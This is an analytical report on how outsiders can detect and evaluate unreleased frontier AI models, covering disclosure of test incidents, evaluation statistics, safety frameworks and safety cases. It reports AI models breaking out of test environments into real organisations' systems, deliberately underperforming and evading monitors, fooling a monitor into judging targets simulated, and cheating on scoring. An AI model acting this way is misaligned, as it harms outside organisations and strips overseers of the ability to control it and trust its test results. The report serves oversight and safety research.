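The date Meta learned of its incidents is inferred from Irregular's statement that it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google may have learned of its incidents from that notice or found them itself. Which of these happened matters for judging Google's monitoring, and the notice and Google's incident log should show which it was.

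Developers spent much of this time unaware that anything had happened. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents six days after finding them, so nearly all of the delay came before it searched for them. Live monitoring of the tests might have shortened that delay, but a reporting deadline would have made little difference. Google, however, knew for at least 49 days before the public did. It considered a public announcement unnecessary because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

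OpenAI was slow both to identify the Medicare breach and to report it. Identifying it took up to 54 days, emailing the agency took at least 29 more, and the public waited another two weeks. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributes the time between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was necessary because OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs, but it could have sent a preliminary warning and corrected it later. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for how the company handled its response.

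The disclosure dates also make the trouble seem more recent than it was. The announcements came between July and September, but the events in the table date back to January. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and OpenAI also reviewed its earlier activity, which partly explains why so many disclosures came in the summer. The delays in the table are probably shorter than usual, because the table can include only incidents that somebody eventually disclosed.

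### Questions from governments

Governments can demand documents, which gives them an advantage over every other outsider. On 23 November, 157 days after the Medicare breach, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in response to a senator's request. They included the date by which OpenAI had recorded the incident internally and an hour-by-hour account of the official response.

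The documents also show how a warning can go unnoticed. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. The agency found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it on the 19th. Meanwhile, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. The lack of public news during those days reflected the government's caution as well as the company's.

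Governments also question executives in person. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that Australia asked Altman to attend an inquiry and OpenAI offered its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Kwon appeared on 6 October, as did Anthropic. An executive can explain a decision, but access logs and test results are better evidence of which models staff were using.

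Outsiders have difficulty knowing what to ask. In the United States, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter about Meta's incident, calling for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations. The letter cites a Reuters report, so the senator's inquiry came after press coverage. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, since oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Even under a proposed US law that would let regulators request code, data and model weights, officials would first have to know which company to investigate.

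A company can also answer accurately but leave out a relevant model because the question was too narrow. If OpenAI had been asked only about models it planned to release, it could have omitted the one that entered the Medicare portal. A better request would cover every model and checkpoint that staff or automated systems ran during a stated period, including models used only in tests.

### Combining weak signals

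Evidence that a model exists does not show that it is dangerous or that staff are using it, so those questions require other evidence.

| Sign | Does a stronger model exist? | Is it dangerous? | Is the company using it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | Upper limit on training only | No evidence | Little evidence |
| Published results | Good evidence, if the company identifies the model | Indirect at best | Evidence of at least one use |
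| Leaked files | Good evidence, if genuine | The company's own description | Sometimes |
| Insiders' accounts | Good evidence, with names and dates | Only from people who have seen the tests | Often the best early source |
| Accidents | Good evidence | Depends on how the model did it | Evidence of a particular task or test |
| Answers to governments | Strong evidence, if the request is broad enough | Strong evidence, with full test results | Strong evidence, with access logs |

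Investigators can use probability to combine several signs. To take a single sign with invented numbers, suppose an investigator thinks a developer is equally likely to have or not have an internal model far ahead of its public ones. Suppose also that an outside sign would appear within three months 40% of the time if such a model exists, and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the sign appears, the probability of a hidden model rises from 50% to 80%, since 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

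A second sign of the same strength raises the probability from 80% to 94%, but only if the two signs are independent. If the second is a news article based on the first, the probability stays at 80%. The investigator therefore has to trace each report to its origin before counting it.

If no sign appears, the probability falls only from 50% to 40%, since 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4. With a more secretive company, whose hidden model would produce a sign only 15% of the time, it falls to just under 49%. The absence of a sign is weaker evidence the better a company keeps secrets, and in this second case it is almost no evidence that the company has no hidden model.

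This mistake would have been easy to make about Google. By 5 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, but Google had disclosed no such incidents. For more than six weeks, an outsider could have concluded that Google's tests were safer, although the company had known about three incidents of its own since July.

An investigator can record such a gap as "unknown" and note who would have seen the evidence and whether anyone looked. A documented search is much more informative than silence, but it can still miss things. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the January breach because it left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company found the breach while assembling material for METR, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that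 this scan flagged.

The wider search found all four known breaches again and no others as serious. This is reasonably good evidence that the transcripts it covered contain no others that serious, because Anthropic disclosed the size of the search and the method caught the known cases. The evidence would be stronger if someone other than Claude had checked a sample. In separate tests, Anthropic found that the reasoning Mythos 5 wrote during its breach could lead an automated monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated.

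## Testing a model that has not been released

Outside evidence is rarely enough to tell whether a hidden model is dangerous, so someone with access has to test it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how the forum's members, who are frontier developers, usually do this. Testers choose when to test, remove the model's refusals, draw out as much ability as they can and compare the results with a capability threshold. Someone in authority then decides what happens to the model. These practices are common but not mandatory, so an investigator has to check which ones a given company followed.

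### When to test

Testing can begin while the model is still in training. One early sign that takes little compute to check is a sudden drop in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on scientific or technical text. This can appear before the model can take an ordinary test. Some developers watch for such drops and test more thoroughly when they see one. If those tests confirm a danger, the developers can tighten security for the rest of the training run. The forum also advises looking closely at unexpectedly poor results, because the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

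Early tests are better at showing that a model may be dangerous than at showing that it is safe. Nobody can yet reliably predict the real-world effect of a given benchmark gain, and a partly trained model may score badly only because it hasn't learned to follow instructions.

The next point for testing is just before staff start using the model. The forum reasons that tests for misuse by people with few resources can wait, because such misuse usually requires a wide release. But a model that can act on its own, deceive its testers or attract a capable thief may be dangerous well before a wide release. Automated comparisons take days, and a closer examination of a model near a threshold takes a few days to a couple of weeks. Both are short compared with the time that GPT-4 or Mythos Preview spent in internal use.

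Companies differ in whether they finish outside testing before using a model widely in-house. When the Future of Life Institute asked developers about this in 2025, one company said it had finished the tests before broad internal use, and another said it had finished them afterwards. A third had completed only the outside tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) beforehand. One company reported no formal testing requirements for internal use, while another said it required the same effort as for a release. OpenAI replied that a model at its Critical level would need extra safeguards during development whether or not the company released it, and that it had no such model at the time. These are self-reports from a few companies, but they show that the industry had no common practice.

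A developer also needs to test again after a material change, such as more reinforcement learning or new tools. Some developers test one checkpoint and then use automated measurements to check that later training has not changed the model much. The forum says this method is not yet reliable, so developers allow for capability gains that the measurements miss. An investigator can compare the date of the last full test with the date of the last change to the weights.

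Some versions may never be tested. Developers may exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computing power, unless the models are specialised in something like biological data. If the exemption is carelessly written, an existing model that the developer has fine-tuned for hacking could therefore go untested.

### Removing refusals and bringing out ability

A model's refusal to write an exploit doesn't show whether it could write one. Testers therefore begin elicitation with a helpful-only version, which the forum calls a low-refusal model, and may also give it more computing time. The score depends on both the model and this set-up, so an investigator who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the model lacks the capability or the testers did too little to elicit it.

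The forum recommends that testers match their effort to what a realistic adversary could do. For a public model, that might be an amateur using tricks that circulate online. An unreleased model has fewer potential adversaries, but they are more capable. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights could have its own specialists retrain them, and an employee might already have the helpful-only version. Testers therefore have good reason to try harder with an unreleased model. They also need to repeat old tests on models that the company keeps in storage, because elicitation methods improve and old results can become outdated even if the weights haven't changed.

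OpenAI did a thorough test of this kind in 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. To learn what a hostile user could turn the model into, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with other models on tests of dangerous capability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold in both fields. gpt-oss might have slightly increased what open models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

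The study is reassuring only if OpenAI judged o3 correctly and tried as hard as a real attacker would. Its findings also apply only to gpt-oss, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026.

### When the test creates the danger

Tuning gpt-oss for harm added little danger, because anyone would soon be able to do the same. When a model stays inside the company, a version tuned only to measure the danger may be more dangerous than any other existing model. Without the tuning, the developer may underestimate what a thief could do with the weights, but tuning creates a more dangerous model that could itself be stolen.

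A developer can reduce this problem by starting with the mildest methods and stopping as soon as the model crosses the threshold, since the decision usually depends on whether the model crosses it, not how far. It can also tune the model on isolated machines, give few people access to the tuned version and erase the weights afterwards. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, two companies said they gave staff access to helpful-only models for a limited time and only if they had a legitimate research need. An investigator should ask for a list of every tuned version, with its users and the date the company erased it.

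The hardest case is a model that scores just below the threshold after mild elicitation. Stronger elicitation is most informative here, but also most likely to produce a dangerous model. The developer can avoid this choice by treating the model as if it had already crossed the threshold. OpenAI did much the same in August, when it tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Some harmless models will get expensive safeguards as a result, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is to build the dangerous version to make sure.

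### Scoring the model and deciding

The easiest way to assess a model is to compare it with an older one. If it does no better on biology tests than a model the developer already considers safe, the developer can clear it quickly. This doesn't help when a model outperforms all earlier ones, as an unreleased flagship often will. It can also mislead if the developer compares each model only with the one before, because five successive gains of 10% compound to 61% even if no single gain looks alarming. Many developers therefore decide in advance how large a gain, or how long an interval, will trigger deeper tests.

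In a closer examination, experts identify the obstacles that currently keep people from causing severe harm. They might judge, for example, that novices lack the laboratory skills to make a biological weapon. If the model falls well short of an expert in that area, the developer can conclude that the obstacle remains. But the experts may have chosen the wrong obstacle. Testing models one at a time also misses what two of them could do together, which matters particularly inside a company whose staff can use several models.

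The most realistic tests simulate a large part of an attack. In biology, researchers can compare novices who have the model with novices who have only ordinary online resources. In hacking, the model can attack an imitation of a company's network. These tests take a lot of work to build, and biology trials also need enough participants to distinguish a real effect from chance, so developers can't run them on every checkpoint.

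Most developers keep the people who test models separate from the people who build them. Some also give the final decision to someone in neither group, who can stop a release or further training. Testers sometimes write down their methods and scoring rules before they begin. An investigator should ask for that plan and check its date, because a company that sets the pass mark after seeing the score can always choose one that its model meets.

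People can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the risk that AI will take over AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because a warning should come before the danger does. But if a developer treats every doubtful case as below the threshold, it will get its warnings late.

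### What ten attempts can show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published some of the most detailed results on a withheld model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so more tokens would probably have helped.

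Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about how often a model succeeds. If it succeeds in 3 of them, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

Failing every attempt is also weaker evidence of inability than it seems. A model with a true success rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^10 chance of failing ten times in a row. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 26%, so ten failures rule out only rates above about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). A much lower rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

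Testers would need 299 failures in a row to rule out success rates above 1% with the same confidence. AISI later reported a median cost of $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on a harder network. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $50,000. Failed runs may cost more if they use up the whole budget, but the total would still be small for a frontier developer. It is therefore hard to excuse running only a few attempts when a decision depends on the result.

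Later models and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a second network that the earlier version had failed to finish. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a better-protected network whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. The number of runs comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The ranges in the last column are calculated as above.

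| Model | Simulated network | Complete successes | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 72% to 100% |
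| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could be due to luck. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would still get at least 6 of the 9 successes in 20 attempts about 18% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that its estimates can change with later versions of a model, even without a new release, which is a good reason to treat every new checkpoint as a possible material change.

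The Zero Energy results are much less likely to be due to luck, particularly since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. They still don't show that Astra could break into every company's network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team responding to alarms. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a set-up error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

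### How much outsiders get to see

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) tested much broader access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about capabilities, internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress. METR assessed each company over a fixed period instead of waiting for a launch, which suits models that may never be released. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

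The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions, but they deserve more weight as a finding about the industry than as reassurance about any one developer. An investigator with stronger powers could compare the models METR received with a full list of checkpoints, to confirm that METR had been given the most capable ones.

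METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but it does not appear to have published a second four-company report by early December, and its newer assessments cover only Anthropic. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

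METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was based on far more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access it had begun giving METR by mid-October as "employee-like". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the investigation lasted 11 weeks and covered three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. An outside body had at last studied such models within months of their completion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

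METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions, so readers at least know that they must take some of its judgement on trust. But better access made that judgement both better informed and harder for outsiders to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also fair, since publishing research methods could speed up the race. A regulator who could read the unredacted version could check METR's judgement without the methods being made public.

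### How tests fail

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Suppose a model can finish a task 60% of the time, but it recognises half of all tests and fails those on purpose. Testers would measure a success rate of 30%. Running 1,000 attempts instead of 10 would only make them more confident in the wrong number. The ranges in the table above account for chance, but not for deliberate failure.

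The Frontier Model Forum did not yet consider it a significant risk that models would underperform without being told to. OpenAI has since found that Astra can underperform undetected when testers push it to evade monitoring. This is evidence of ability more than inclination, but it means that a low score is no longer enough to show that a model like Astra lacks a capability. Claude's break-ins during supposed simulations showed that it is also dangerous to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

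Testers used to have a fairly simple way to check whether a model was holding back: reading its chain of thought. This check is weaker for Astra, which is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating there. It still has some value, especially for tasks that need long reasoning, because OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary text. The forum suggests cross-checking a model's answers, and testers can also compare its results on related tasks. Further training that rewards success might overcome deliberate failure, but it would again risk creating the dangerous model that the test was supposed to detect.

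Good behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret, because, as Cotra points out, training may have taught the model only to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

Other tests fail because they are too easy. In AISI's collection of shorter hacking exercises, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps this limit low so that it can still compare models. Without it, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can manage. The results then show that a model can complete the hardest tasks, but not how much harder a task it could complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with measuring skills for AI research.

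Building harder tests takes time. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. A developer that relies on last year's tests could therefore find that its model passes all of them, without learning how much more the model can do.

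Scores can also be too high. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the test or cheated in another way. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of successful runs before counting them. But they should not record cheating only as a failure, because a model that can break into its own scoring system has shown a different and possibly more worrying skill.

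Testing an unreleased model can harm outsiders. Developers' hacking tests led to several of the break-ins of 2026, and government testing has gone wrong too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It was ready to resume most of its testing around 1 October.

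AISI had allowed internet access to give the agents the tools a real attacker would have. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is much safer but may understate what a model could do with outside tools and information. To restore that realism safely, testers will have to build a simulated internet good enough for the model to use, and a capable model may detect the simulation.

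## Setting limits on training and internal use

Once tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, its developer has to decide whether training and internal use can continue. Safety frameworks should govern that decision, but they contain more promises about release than about development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared twelve companies' policies. All twelve companies promised protections for the models they deploy, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

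### OpenAI's rules for development

OpenAI has already placed a model, Astra, at its highest level, so the wording of its rules has had practical consequences. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It aims to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

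At High, the lower of its two thresholds, OpenAI requires security controls during development and, in most cases, safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches High in hacking, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model before large-scale internal use. At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans" and commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

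OpenAI could end this halt by finishing a document, because the standard only has to be "specified" and OpenAI writes it. Elsewhere the framework is stricter and requires that the safeguards also "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI doesn't say how sure it has to be that they do. For that reason, the AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", though it welcomed the attention to misaligned models in internal use. An investigator could ask what failure rate OpenAI was willing to accept when it restarted Astra's training, and who recorded it.

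The self-improvement threshold matters most for internal use, since a company can speed up its own research without releasing anything. A model counts as Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for instance, in four weeks) and keep up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI could build about three more generations before it knew whether a model met the second test. At the High level, the self-improvement rules require only better security, so staff could keep using the model to build its successor.

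The framework doesn't automatically cover every unreleased model. It covers models that OpenAI plans to release and important internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI adds a checkpoint from the middle of development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. This fails when the forecast is wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports Pachocki's explanation of why nobody was monitoring the model that escaped in July: the company had underestimated what it could do. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

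OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it then designated Astra as Critical under that text. It has also added rules through blog posts, such as compulsory monitoring of reinforcement learning for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The published framework no longer contains all of OpenAI's rules, so anyone checking the company's conduct needs the internal rules in force on a given date.

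A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. When OpenAI released it in May, the company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included internal practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's commitment to those practices is voluntary.

### What the other frameworks promise

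METR's comparison shows how the main developers' policies stood in December 2025. The table adds Anthropic's later change.

| Developer | Dangers covered | Condition for halting development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | Yes, at Critical |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research; hacking | Yes, but Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026 |
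| Google DeepMind | The same weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Yes |
| Meta | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | Yes, if it cannot reduce a critical risk |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | None |

Meta makes the plainest promise, saying "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk. But its policy has no threshold for automated AI research, so the promise wouldn't cover a model that did most of the work of Meta's researchers unless the model was also dangerous in biology, chemistry or hacking.

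xAI's policy had conditions for stopping deployment but not development. It could have withheld a dangerous model from the public, gone on training it and kept every promise in the document. Even its thresholds and procedures were ones that xAI "may utilize".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nine months later, the company delayed pretraining its next model anyway. The delay is evidence of caution, but Anthropic could have gone ahead without breaking its policy.

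### When a rival moves first

OpenAI's framework allows it to weaken its safeguards if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its previous policy, OpenAI would not release anything above medium risk.

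The same result could also come about less visibly. When OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are good enough, its reviewers also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' deployed models. The framework doesn't require a public announcement when a rival's product changes that judgement, so the evidence would be in the internal review.

Meta's definition of a threshold may have a similar effect. It depends on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a literal reading, Meta's model may fall below the threshold once a rival's public model enables the same attack. OpenAI avoids this problem in its High threshold for biology by comparing the model with the tools of 2021, a baseline that competitors can't change.

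Rival clauses make the most sense for products. If criminals can already use a competitor's unprotected hacking model, strict refusals in OpenAI's model barely slow them, but hinder defenders and drive away customers. A careful company that loses its market may also lose its influence over how others behave. And companies might abandon a rule that none of them could sustain, as Anthropic did with its pledge, whereas OpenAI's clause at least requires it to say that it is relaxing its safeguards.

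This reasoning does not apply to development. A rival's careless security doesn't make OpenAI's weights harder to steal or its sandbox stronger. Suppose a careless rival has a 10% chance of losing control of a model in a given year and OpenAI has a 2% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98, or about 12%. If OpenAI relaxes until its own risk is 9%, it is still stricter than its rival, but the combined chance rises to 18%. That would meet OpenAI's condition about staying stricter than the rival, though its condition about overall risk ought to forbid it.

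If every developer promised only to be slightly more careful than the least careful one, standards across the industry could fall towards the lowest. Precautions fall in a similar way between close competitors in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

OpenAI's clause also covers models that a rival has developed but not released, and it would be hard to invoke honestly in those cases. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A company in that position can't rigorously confirm much about a competitor's unreleased model. If OpenAI ever invokes the clause over such a model, a regulator should ask for the evidence on the day of the announcement.

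The condition that Semafor attributes to Anthropic is much easier to meet. It requires only that a competitor be close behind, even if no competitor has done anything careless, and the leading companies are usually close to one another.

### Safety cases for training runs

Someone has to show that the safeguards a framework requires are adequate. Companies in some safety-critical industries do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning.

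On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models reached the internet during training, OpenAI proposed applying the idea to its own training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company regards a full safety case as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings surprises that make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

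In the documentation, the developer would have to argue that the run is not teaching the model to misbehave, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Evidence would include checks of the training data by people and AI agents, and graders that penalise a model for exploiting its test environment. The automated graders would not see the model's chain of thought, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its real reasoning. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and to set levels at which such recognition would block further work.

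The developer would also have to show that a misbehaving model could not escape its sandbox. OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from the training run to attack the sandbox and every service the model can reach, then fixing whatever they break. Finally, live monitoring would have to catch nearly all harmful actions and automatically pause the run after a serious alert. Records of what the agents did would go into storage that nobody, including the agents, could alter.

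These protections are supposed to make up for one another's failures, so a safety case depends on how independent those failures are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of trying to escape during a run, the sandbox fails to stop 5% of attempts, and the monitors miss 10% of escapes. If the failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 1 in 2,000. But a model clever enough to beat the sandbox may also be good at deceiving monitors. If the monitors miss half of such escapes, the chance rises to 1 in 400. This is a real concern because Astra was able to evade some monitors when told to.

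OpenAI limited the guidelines to reinforcement learning. They would have covered the September incident, but a literal reading excludes the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. They also leave out pretraining and ordinary internal use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for more stages of a model's development and use: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defences against misuse after release. It also described a safety review before each stage.

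OpenAI still judges its own safety cases. Under the 2025 framework, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who stand to lose from stopping a run therefore also decide whether it stops. A modest change would be to give an outside reviewer a copy of the safety case before the run continues, so that the reviewer could at least record an objection.

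The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the proposal would be enough but thinks that fully implementing it would put developers "miles ahead" of where they are. OpenAI said in September that it was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules. Until those rules exist, the best evidence of progress would be a dated safety case for a particular run, preferably one that led the company to change or stop the run.

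### A common limit on prediction error

In November 2026, OpenAI published a proposal by Pachocki that would apply even earlier in development. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Perplexity is measured during pretraining, so a developer would know it was near a limit before it taught the model to use tools or gave staff access.

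A language model reads text in tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To measure log-perplexity, researchers take *N* tokens of text that the model has not seen in training. For each one, they record *p*, the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), where *n* = *N*.

A perfect predictor would score 0. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, because ln 0.5 = −0.69. The middle column below converts Pachocki's figures into the typical probability (a geometric average) given to the correct token, assuming the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual.

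| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, not yet known |

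Pachocki argues that ordinary tests go out of date, and that nobody knows which new abilities to test for next. By contrast, prediction error has remained OpenAI's main measure of pretraining for years. He also worries about how quickly AI could improve pretraining. Mathematical results came one after another once OpenAI switched to the model at about 0.76, and he thinks AI could conceivably produce a similar rush of pretraining improvements as soon as 2027. AI would help with safety research too, but he doubts that safety research would keep up.

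Before crossing a limit, developers would have to reach a "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. They would also need shared norms for evaluating models beyond the limit and looking for flaws in their safety cases by the time anyone first uses those models. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the company left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

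The proposal therefore still lacks a binding number and a test for the milestone. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is only a forecast of where new abilities may appear. For a limit to work, developers would have to agree on both the number and the test before a model reached it, because a company that already had such a model would have a strong incentive to judge its own monitoring good enough.

### What prediction error misses

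Gains after pretraining are the biggest problem, as Pachocki concedes. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without improving its score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. A limit of 0.85 would probably have allowed GPT-5.2.

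A limit on pretraining would also not apply when a developer deliberately trains a dangerous capability into a model through fine-tuning, as happened with GPT-5.4 Cyber.

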